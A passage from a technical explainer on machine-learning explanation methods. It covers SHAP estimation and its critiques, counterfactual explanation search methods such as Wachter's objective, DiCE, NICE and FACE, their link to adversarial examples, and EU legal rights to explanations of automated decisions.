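The standard improvement is to score each sampled subset together with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the first subset removed. Practitioners knew that this improved the estimates before anyone could explain why in general. One explanation comes from PolySHAP, whose regression includes terms for combinations of features and then splits each combination's coefficient equally among its members, as in the loan model. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that ordinary Kernel SHAP with complementary subsets gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with a term for every pair of features, without fitting those terms.

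Explicit terms soon make the regression slow. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the regression's running time grows with the square of the number of terms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues reduce this time by using another property of the Shapley value. The value depends only on the differences between the scores of complementary subsets. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the part of the score that affects those differences, and it uses a fast tree-based model to estimate which combinations are worth including.

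In a comparison with ten other estimators on eight datasets, using about 100 queries per feature, OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four datasets with 60 or more features, but some other method beat it on each of the four smaller ones. On the largest, which has 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.56 for the next best method, 0.75 for an improved version of Kernel SHAP and 2.7 for random orders. These methods reduce the computation needed to estimate SHAP values without changing what the values mean.

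### What Tree SHAP exploits

In 2018, Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced Tree SHAP, a much faster method for models made of decision trees, such as random forests. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, called a leaf, which holds a score. When a question concerns a missing feature, Tree SHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It then computes the score for any subset of features as a weighted average of the leaves' scores, without sampling.

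Each leaf's contribution to that average depends only on the features tested on the path to it, usually a small fraction of all the features. The algorithm can therefore go through the leaves instead of the $2^M$ subsets. The method extends to forests because attributions are linear, so a feature's attribution for a sum of trees is the sum of its attributions for the individual trees.

Tree SHAP needs the trees themselves, so it is not a black-box method. Its results also depend on how the trees were grown. Frye and colleagues applied it to a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. Compared with the usual way of replacing missing features, Tree SHAP gave more credit to the most predictive drug and somewhat less to the others. According to them, this is because trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and Tree SHAP favours features that appear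 early.

### What an equal split hides

SHAP's output for the loan model is two numbers, 0.50 and 0.20. A reader can't tell from them that 0.2 of the score appears only when both entries are present, or that each attribution includes half of it. The following three models, starting with the original, show how much this missing information can matter.

| Income | Savings | Original | No interaction | Stronger interaction |
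|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| kept | blanked | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| blanked | kept | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| blanked | blanked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *Joint effect* | | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

SHAP attributes 0.50 to income and 0.20 to savings in all three models. But if the lender approves applicants who score above 0.5, blanking the savings leads to a refusal only in the third model. An applicant therefore can't find out from the SHAP values whether her savings were essential to her approval.

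This happens because of the property that OddSHAP uses. Moving from one column to another raises or lowers both middle scores by the same amount. Those rows are complements of each other, so the difference between them stays at 0.3 and the Shapley values don't change. Ignoring whatever cannot affect the Shapley values helps an estimator, but here it means ignoring the entire joint effect.

### Are the axioms the right ones?

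In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms fit cooperative games better than they fit explanations. They are most sceptical of linearity. Without it, one could give zero to the dummies and divide the total equally among the other features, which would give income and savings 0.35 each. That rule satisfies the other three axioms but is useless as an explanation. The uniqueness of the Shapley value therefore depends mostly on linearity. Kumar and colleagues accept that linearity makes sense for models that add up separate effects, but they see little reason to want it for other models.

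Their example is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. Suppose there are two features with values 8 and 0.5, so the output is 4. If either feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so SHAP gives 2 to each. Yet raising the smaller feature by 1 would add 8 to the output, while raising the larger one by 1 would add only 0.5. The equal split is defensible only for a reader who wants to know the effect of losing a feature, since losing either one reduces the expected output to zero. The attributions don't help a reader who wants to know which change would affect the output most.

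Kumar and colleagues make a related point with a model of one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, the highest possible score. The average score is 0, so the feature's attribution is +2. This person might conclude that raising $x$ would raise the score, but any change to $x$ would lower it.

A more formal criticism uses a stricter definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. In the expression "1 OR 0", for example, the first value guarantees a result of 1, so the second is irrelevant. But if each unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the second still gets a Shapley value of −1/8, while the first gets 3/8. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can even get zero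 while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for true-or-false functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

Whether this refutes SHAP depends on what one wants from it. The −1/8 is arithmetically correct. To someone who doesn't yet know the first value, learning that the second is 0 lowers the chance of a 1 from 3/4 to 1/2, and SHAP counts half of that drop, or 1/8. SHAP averages over states of partial knowledge, while the stricter definition depends only on which feature values are enough to settle the result. But many people who read a SHAP chart probably take a large number to mean that the feature decided the outcome, and the proofs are a fair warning to them.

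Sarpong and Commey reply more generally that they think asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually a badly posed question, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that everyone should use the Shapley value because it is unique. Its uniqueness depends on four axioms, so someone who rejects one of them can reasonably choose another method.

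Lundberg and Lee did have some evidence that people's sense of fairness matches the Shapley value. They asked online workers to divide credit in two small problems. In the first, a sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough, but 2 with both. In the second, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each question the best scorer got right. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom in a patient with both, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The most common answers among the 30 people given the first problem and the 52 given the second agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods, including LIME.

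These problems involved dividing credit among two or three players, which is what the Shapley value was designed to do. Studies closer to ordinary use have had less encouraging results. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and co-authors in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and co-authors that found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

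### Tests on models with known answers

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested whether the software computes attributions accurately, using models whose true contributions they could work out. Each model was a sum of separate effects, some involving several features, so the true contribution of each effect was its value in the sum. They generated 2,000 such formulas at random and also trained models of this form on real data.

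Error here is the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 when they are in the same proportions. For models built from smooth curves, SHAP's error was 0.001 on Boston house prices and 0.003 on credit data, while LIME's was 0.709 and 0.949. For neural networks built as sums, LIME's errors fell to 0.182 and 0.193 on the same two datasets, and SHAP's was 0.001 on both. On images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error rose to 0.049, still below LIME's 0.253. On the random formulas, every method became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

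The axioms almost guarantee SHAP's lead, so it is less impressive than it looks. Linearity separates effects that share no features. Completeness makes the attributions within each effect add up to its value minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Exact Shapley values would therefore get a perfect score if missing features were replaced in the usual way. SHAP's remaining errors come mostly from estimation. The test is good evidence that the SHAP software estimates Shapley values well on small tabular models.

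When an effect involves several features, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the attributions of those features before comparing them with the true effect, so their comparison cannot show whether SHAP splits interactions sensibly. For the loan model, they would compare 0.50 + 0.20 with 0.70, and an explainer that gave all the credit to savings would also pass.

### Reporting interactions in long inputs

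A single number per feature can hide interactions, so several generalisations of the Shapley value also give a number to every pair or triple of features. Because they have to consider every possible combination, in practice they only work for up to about 20 features, far fewer than the number of words in a typical document.

*SPEX* avoids this by assuming that only a few combinations matter and choosing which words to mask so that it can find those few without checking the rest. The masking patterns come from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. One of its examples is a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score words individually give positive attributions to both "never" and "fails". SPEX reports the double negative as a unit, which is more useful because masking "never" alone changes the model's prediction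 to negative.

Faithfulness can be tested by masking random features and predicting the model's output. On long inputs, SPEX improved faithfulness by up to 20 per cent over methods that give one number per feature. *ProxySPEX* reports that SHAP does worse on this measure than always guessing the average output. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP because the random masks remove about half the features, and Kernel SHAP gives such inputs the least weight. Still, the result is a reason not to use SHAP values to predict what a model will do when much of a long document is missing.

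SPEX also suggested a cause for one mistake. Its developers altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one example, and masking words can't confirm where the behaviour came from.

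With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions among up to five of them. That is far fewer than the roughly 79 million possible combinations, but still a serious obstacle when the model is large. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries for the same accuracy. It relies on the fact that when a group of features has an important joint effect in a language model, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by dropping one feature from an important group were also important. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to imitate the language model and extracts the interactions from them.

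ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than those of a Lasso with one coefficient per feature, depending on the number of queries. About 200 terms were enough to keep that accuracy, but that is still a lot for a person to read. ProxySPEX can also estimate ordinary Shapley values. According to Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, it beats Kernel SHAP when there are fewer than five queries per feature and does about as well when there are more.

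There is less evidence that the reported interactions are the right ones. SPEX's developers compared them with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question, and SPEX recovered more of these than other interaction methods did. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators listed the sentences without indicating how they combine. A match shows that SPEX found relevant passages, which a method without interactions might also have found. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

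## How nearest counterfactuals are found

Almost any refused application has many altered versions that would have been approved. A counterfactual explanation usually reports the one nearest to the original. To find it, an analyst needs a definition of distance and a search method, and the definition matters at least as much as the search method.

### The objective

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to fit past cases. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. If $x$ is the original input, $f$ the model and $y'$ the wanted score, the counterfactual is the $x'$ that solves

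$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the target score, $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty, and $d$ is the distance from the original input. In practice, the method solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

The distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

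$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD of income is the median gap between each person's income and the median income. Dividing each change by its feature's MAD puts incomes, ages and exam results on comparable scales, so a change counts as large if it is large relative to the usual differences between people. The standard deviation would also do this, but a few very rich applicants can inflate it, while they hardly affect the MAD.

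### One applicant, several nearest changes

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least 10, where income is measured in MAD units of £10,000 and savings in MAD units of £5,000. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 8, so she needs 2 more points. She could get them from 1 more unit of income, 2 more units of savings, or a mixture.

The summed distance is 1 for the income change, 2 for the savings change, and somewhere in between for any mixture of the two. The explanation is therefore that she needed £10,000 more income. Minimising the summed distance tends to produce short explanations like this because it changes only the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance.

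Straight-line distance gives a different answer. The shortest line from her position to the approval boundary meets it at a right angle, at an income of 3.8 and savings of 2.4. Its length is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.89$, which is less than 1. The explanation is now that she needed £8,000 more income and £2,000 more savings. Two other common definitions of distance give answers that differ from both of these.

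| Distance | Nearest change that leads to approval |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | income +1 |
| Straight line | income +0.8 and savings +0.4 |
| Largest single change | income +0.67 and savings +0.67 |
| Number of features changed | income by 1 or more, or savings by 2 or more |

Each row is a true statement about the lender's rule. Scaling also affects which change is nearest. If the analyst added up the changes in pounds without scaling them, every mixture that just reaches the boundary would total £10,000, so there would be no single nearest change.

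The example also shows why $\lambda$ has to grow. With the summed distance and $\lambda = 1$, the objective is smallest at an income rise of 0.875, which gives a score of 9.75 and another refusal. The shortfall is $1/(4\lambda)$, so it shrinks as $\lambda$ rises but never reaches zero. Someone who gives advice based on such a search should check that the classifier approves the changed application.

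Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance had equally large effects on the counterfactuals for a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are race, grade average before law school and score on the entrance exam (the LSAT). They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One student, recorded as white, had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48.0 and an above-average prediction.

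| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Summed differences, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first answer is impossible, since no student has a negative grade average. It was nearest because grade averages span only a few points, so even an absurd change to one is small compared with a change in the exam score. The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the first searches also returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed the race values by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

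### What the applicant needs to know

The phrase "without opening the black box" in their title mainly concerns the person who receives the explanation. None of their three aims requires her to follow the model's internal logic. To understand the refusal, she needs to know which facts about her it depended on, and to change the next decision, she needs a target. To contest this one, she can check whether the lender had the right figure for her income, or whether the decision depended on something it shouldn't have.

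When the law-school network was tested, the nearest counterfactuals for the two students recorded as black included a change of race to white, which is direct evidence that race affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, even though the same network was using it. A counterfactual reveals some of the facts a decision depends on, so a company can't use one that omits race to show that race played no part.

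Wachter and colleagues search for the nearest counterfactual with ADAM, a standard training algorithm that follows the model's gradients. The search is therefore not fully black-box, since someone who can only send inputs and read scores doesn't have those gradients. She can estimate them by nudging each feature in turn, but this takes many more queries. Estimation doesn't help with a random forest, because its score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at each threshold, so small nudges usually don't change it.

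Gradient search also cannot guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual, because it can settle at a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. They suggest using the other results as alternative explanations.

### Offering several counterfactuals

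A single counterfactual may be useless to the person who gets it. The applicant in the example might be unable to raise her income but able to borrow savings from her family. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method by Mothilal and co-authors, therefore searches for a set of counterfactuals at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards variety.

The reward is the determinant of the matrix of pairwise similarities between the counterfactuals in the set. For two counterfactuals with similarity $s$, between 0 and 1, the reward is $1 - s^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they are very different. One counterfactual that raises income and another that raises savings would therefore score higher than two that raise income by slightly different amounts.

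DiCE doesn't guarantee that it will find the nearest counterfactual, or any at all. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, ran it with access to gradients on three datasets. On one of them, a census dataset, it found no counterfactual for 2 of 500 people. They prefer to get variety by requiring each new counterfactual to be at least a set distance from the earlier ones and otherwise as near to the person as possible. With six counterfactuals per person, their sets were about as varied as DiCE's and much closer to the person.

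### Exact search

Mohammadi and colleagues can guarantee the nearest counterfactual because they give a solver a description of the whole network. Each unit in their networks either passes on a positive number unchanged (on) or turns a negative one into zero (off). When every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and finding the nearest point that satisfies it is easy. The difficulty is that the number of on-off patterns doubles with every unit. The solver treats each unit's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1, an approach called mixed-integer programming.

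The search saves time by looking close to the person first. Within a small radius, many units can't switch state, so the solver can ignore most of the patterns. One version starts with a very small radius and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual. In the loan example, with the summed distance and a first radius of 0.1, the search would find nothing up to 0.8 and then succeed at 1.6. It would then repeatedly halve the gap between those two radii, closing in on the nearest counterfactual's distance of 1.

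In theory this finds the nearest counterfactual for everyone, under any distance that the solver can handle. It also accepts rules such as "age can only go up". In practice, Mohammadi and colleagues report that rounding problems in large networks sometimes make the solver miss a counterfactual or return one that isn't the nearest. In their main tests, on networks with two layers of ten units, their method was faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals, but on larger networks DiCE was sometimes faster. An earlier exact method, MACE, could run forever on networks with about 20 units.

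The solver needs every weight in the network, so an outsider can't use it. Its result is guaranteed to be nearest only under the distance the analyst chose. Depending on that choice, an exact solver would return "income +1" or "income +0.8 and savings +0.4", with the same guarantee.

### Starting from a real case

NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations; Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) needs only the classifier's scores and a set of past cases. It starts with the training example most similar to the input that the model correctly places in the other class, called the nearest unlike neighbour. It then copies the neighbour's values into the original input one feature at a time, each time choosing the feature with the highest reward, and stops as soon as the decision flips.

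Suppose the nearest approved applicant has an income of 4.5 and savings of 3. Copying the income alone gives 2 × 4.5 + 2 = 11, which is enough, so NICE would stop and report a rise of 1.5. That is half a unit more than necessary, because NICE copies the neighbour's values exactly and never tries the ones in between. But it always finds a counterfactual, because if no partial copy works, the last step reproduces the neighbour itself, which the model is known to approve.

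Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets. For each dataset they used a neural network and a random forest, and explained 200 predictions per model. They gave none of the methods access to gradients. Without gradients, DiCE found a counterfactual for 70.1 per cent of the neural networks' predictions and 63.3 per cent of the random forests'. It took about two minutes per explanation on the neural networks and more than half an hour on the forests. The slowest version of NICE averaged 0.08 seconds on the neural networks and 2.1 seconds on the forests.

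NICE's designers ran this comparison, and it puts DiCE at a disadvantage. DiCE is built to use gradients, and it found counterfactuals for almost everyone when it had them. The comparison is still a fair test of what someone without access to the model's internals could expect. Coverage matters in lending because a bank that must give reasons for every refusal can't use a method that finds no counterfactual for a third of them.

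### Close or plausible

The four versions of NICE differ in what they reward, so comparing them helps show how much favoring closeness worsens counterfactuals in other ways. Brughmans and colleagues ranked all ten methods on each prediction, with 1 as the best. The table gives the average ranks for the neural networks, and its last column gives the share of counterfactuals that also worked on the random forest trained on the same data.

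| Version of NICE | Closeness to the original | Closeness to training data | Also valid for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole neighbour, unmodified | 5.10 | 1.92 | 94.3% |
| Fewest features changed | 1.86 | 3.86 | 68.3% |
| Smallest distance | 1.72 | 3.92 | 68.7% |
| Most plausible mixture | 3.48 | 2.76 | 81.3% |

The nearest counterfactuals were further from real cases, and almost a third of them failed on the second model. An applicant might spend a year reaching her target and then find that the bank has replaced its classifier. The new classifier is more likely to approve her if her target lies among applicants whom the old one approved correctly.

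But a plausible counterfactual can be harder to learn from, because a real approved applicant will differ from the refused one in many ways that had nothing to do with the decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines two counterfactuals that differ only in that one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, but a woman who receives the longer version would reasonably conclude that her gender counted against her. The nearest counterfactual contains no irrelevant changes, because removing one would always bring it closer.

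FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) requires a plausible route to the counterfactual as well as a plausible end point. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) object that an unsuccessful mortgage applicant with few skills may be told to double her salary, which could be impossible unless she first improves her skills. FACE searches for a route to approval that passes only through combinations of features that occur in the data.

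It treats the training examples as points on a map and joins those that are close together. The cost of a link depends on its length and on how common such cases are along the way. One version of the cost, which *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also uses, is

$$\int -\log p(\gamma(t))\,\lVert\gamma'(t)\rVert\,dt$$

where $\gamma$ is the straight line between the two points and $p$ is the estimated density of the data. A stretch where the density is 0.01 costs almost seven times as much as an equally long stretch where it is 0.5. FACE then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual way to find the shortest route through a network, and returns the approved example that is cheapest to reach.

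The result is a real case at the end of a chain of real cases. It may be far from the nearest counterfactual, and the method returns nothing if no chain reaches an approved case. Because the cases in the chain are different people, the chain doesn't show that any one person could move along it. Showing that would require knowing how the features affect one another. The map can also get large. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that the memory needed in one common implementation grows with the square of the number of examples, and for that reason uses only a fraction of its dataset.

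### Counterfactuals with no real cases behind them

A classifier may have small approval regions that contain no approved applicants. These regions are accidents of training and have little effect on accuracy, because real applications seldom fall into them. But a search for the nearest counterfactual will return a point in one whenever it is closer to the rejected applicant than the main approval region is.

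In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model assigns the same class to every point on the path. To estimate how common unjustified counterfactuals are, they draw a ball around an input, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They fill the ball with random points, keep those the model assigns to that other class, and link nearby points into clusters. They count a cluster as unjustified if they can't connect it to any training example, even after widening the search.

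They found such pockets near 29 to 81 per cent of the inputs, depending on the dataset and model. The highest figure was for a random forest that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. An input counted if it had any pocket nearby, however small. In the same data, an average of 26.6 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the recidivism data, 94 to 98 per cent of the results were justified. The lowest figure was 63 per cent, for two methods on the iris dataset, a small collection of flower measurements. Searches can therefore return unjustified counterfactuals, but the risk varies by dataset, and the pockets near an input overstate it. The method that looked for confident predictions did slightly better than the one that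 looked for the closest change, probably because it went further past the boundary.

Being justified is also a weaker property than being plausible. The loan rule has a single approval region, so all of its counterfactuals are justified, including one with an income larger than any applicant has ever had. Brughmans and colleagues mention the advice to wait until the age of 140, and a continuous path could easily lead to that counterfactual.

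### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. A well-known one is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. Attackers find these inputs by minimising the same kind of objective as a counterfactual search, a distance plus a penalty for missing the wanted class. Wachter and colleagues described one standard attack as essentially a counterfactual under another name. They thought the attacks used unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and often produced images unlike real ones.

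Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. A poor choice of distance still yields a counterfactual, and some adversarial attacks work on physical objects, so their inputs are possible. Browne and Swift consider counterfactuals and adversarial examples formally equivalent and say the difference lies in what the features mean. A person can understand and use "Your income was £10,000 too low" but not a list of 784 slightly altered pixel values, even if both correctly describe the model.

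Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples also differ by definition. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He gives the example of a perfect image classifier. One could still search for the image nearest to a given 3 that the classifier labels 9, and the result would really be a 9. That image is a counterfactual, but a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies anything. A lesser difference, in his view, is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an attack only has to be close enough to work.

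He also explains why the same search produces adversarial examples for images but mostly sensible advice for tabular data. Training images occupy very little of the enormous space of possible images. Images of different classes are usually far apart, so the nearest image that the model labels differently is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such images. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relationships, and a distance measure that favours changing only one or two features tends to leave those relationships intact.

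The argument from the perfect classifier seems sound but doesn't help much in practice, because telling a counterfactual from an adversarial example requires knowing the right label for the changed input. A person can judge whether an altered 3 has become a 9, but not whether an invented applicant with £10,000 more income would have repaid. If a lender's model has picked up a meaningless pattern, such as Freiesleben's example of approving people who declare two more pets, the search will return that change as readily as a change in income, and the resulting explanation will be accurate about the model but useful mainly for deceiving it.

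In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper limits on how far apart the methods' solutions can be, and check these limits on real datasets.

### A test with people

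Developers usually assume that people will find plausible counterfactuals more helpful. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected this too and tested it with an online game. Players looked after a pack of aliens and chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed them. The pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule that depended on three of the plants. After every second round, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a plausible one, defined in the study as one taken from the training data.

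The result was the opposite of what Kuhl and colleagues had predicted. By the last two of the twelve rounds, the group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs. The groups didn't differ in how quickly they decided or how useful they found the explanations. They also didn't differ significantly in how well they could name the plants that mattered. The group with plausible counterfactuals did slightly better at this, though, and was the only one to beat guessing on the relevant plants.

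The study excluded 26 of its 100 participants for inattention and similar reasons, and the difference between the groups' averages over the whole game wasn't significant. The setting also favoured close counterfactuals, because players didn't know what aliens eat and so no diet could seem unrealistic to them, whereas a loan applicant would notice an absurd suggestion. Still, the result fits Freiesleben's point about gender. With a small change, the player can see which plant to adjust, but a real example from the data changes several plants at once, so she has to guess which of them mattered.

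### The legal right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71 also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding, so Wachter and colleagues thought a company owed people only a general overview of how its system works. The counterfactuals they proposed would go further than the law by covering both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part.

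The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the law more generously in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15 entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

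The judgment also comes close to describing a counterfactual. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person the extent to which a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The national court can consider this option, but it is not a general requirement. The Court also left open which variation the company should report. A lender could tell the applicant in the worked example about her income, her savings or both, and each answer would be correct. The company therefore has a good deal of discretion, which it can exercise partly through its choice of distance.

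Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. A person whom such a decision seriously harms can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

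The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment later moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring. Since Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, it will probably have little effect before then.

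## How unrealistic inputs distort attributions

To compute Shapley values, SHAP needs a score for an applicant whose age is known and whose other details are missing. The usual solution is to borrow the missing details from somebody else. The software keeps the applicant's age, copies everything else from a record in the background data, and runs the combined record through the classifier. It does this with many records and averages the scores. In symbols,

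$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $x$ is the applicant, $x'$ is a random record from the background data, $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ is the rest. This is the marginal value function, which the literature also calls interventional or off-manifold. The draw of $x'$ takes no account of the known features, whereas a conditional value function would draw only from cases consistent with them.

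Frye and colleagues call the combined record a splice. Suppose the applicant is 25 and the borrowed record belongs to a 58-year-old who has spent thirty years in one job. When age is known and length of employment isn't, the classifier scores a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws each missing feature separately, so the spliced record can combine details from many people. This simplifies the computation but produces even more impossible records. The study's analysts still rated it the clearest of the variants they saw.

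### What training leaves open

If a combination of features never occurs in the training data, the learning algorithm has no error to correct for it. The classifier still returns a score, which is a by-product of the type of model, its settings and, for a neural network, its random initial weights.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, describe a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". If an analyst removes pixels by turning them black, this tendency will affect the explanation of any picture of a dog. The "dog" score might even rise as parts of the dog are blacked out, and those parts would then seem to count against the correct label.

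### The smallest case

An example with two features shows how far scores on unrealistic inputs can move an attribution. Suppose income and savings are each either high (1) or low (0), and they always agree. Half the applicants are (1,1) and get a score of 1 from the classifier. The other half are (0,0) and get 0. Nobody has a high income and low savings, or the reverse, but the classifier would still give (1,0) some score $a$ and (0,1) some score $b$.

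Take an applicant at (1,1). With both entries known her score is 1, and with neither known it is the average prediction, 1/2. If only her income is known, her savings come from a random record. Half the time they are high and the score is 1, and half the time they are low and the score is $a$. The value of knowing income alone is therefore $(1+a)/2$, and the value of knowing savings alone is $(1+b)/2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

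$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\tfrac{1+a}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[1 - \tfrac{1+b}{2}\Bigr] = \frac{1+a-b}{4}$$

and, by the same steps, $\phi_{\text{savings}} = (1-a+b)/4$. The two add up to 1/2, as completeness requires. How they divide it depends only on $a - b$, the difference between the scores of two kinds of applicant who don't exist.

| The classifier's rule | $a$ | $b$ | Income | Savings |
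|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is high | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Approve if savings are high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average the two entries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Approve only if both are high | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Approve if either is high | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For any real applicant, all five rules give the same score, so no test on real data could tell them apart. Yet income's share ranges from 0 to the full 0.5, depending on the rule. The first two rules could arise in practice. A decision tree trained on these applicants needs only one question, and a question about income works as well as one about savings. Which entry gets all the credit depends on how the training software breaks ties.

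The limits of 0 and 0.5 hold only because the scores lie between 0 and 1. Instead of scores, analysts often explain a classifier's log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Income's share could then be negative or larger than the total.

Drawing each missing feature separately makes the distortion worse. This variant creates mixed applicants even when neither entry is known, so the starting score is $(1+a+b)/4$ instead of 1/2. The scores of these nonexistent applicants then affect the total attribution as well as how it is divided between the features.

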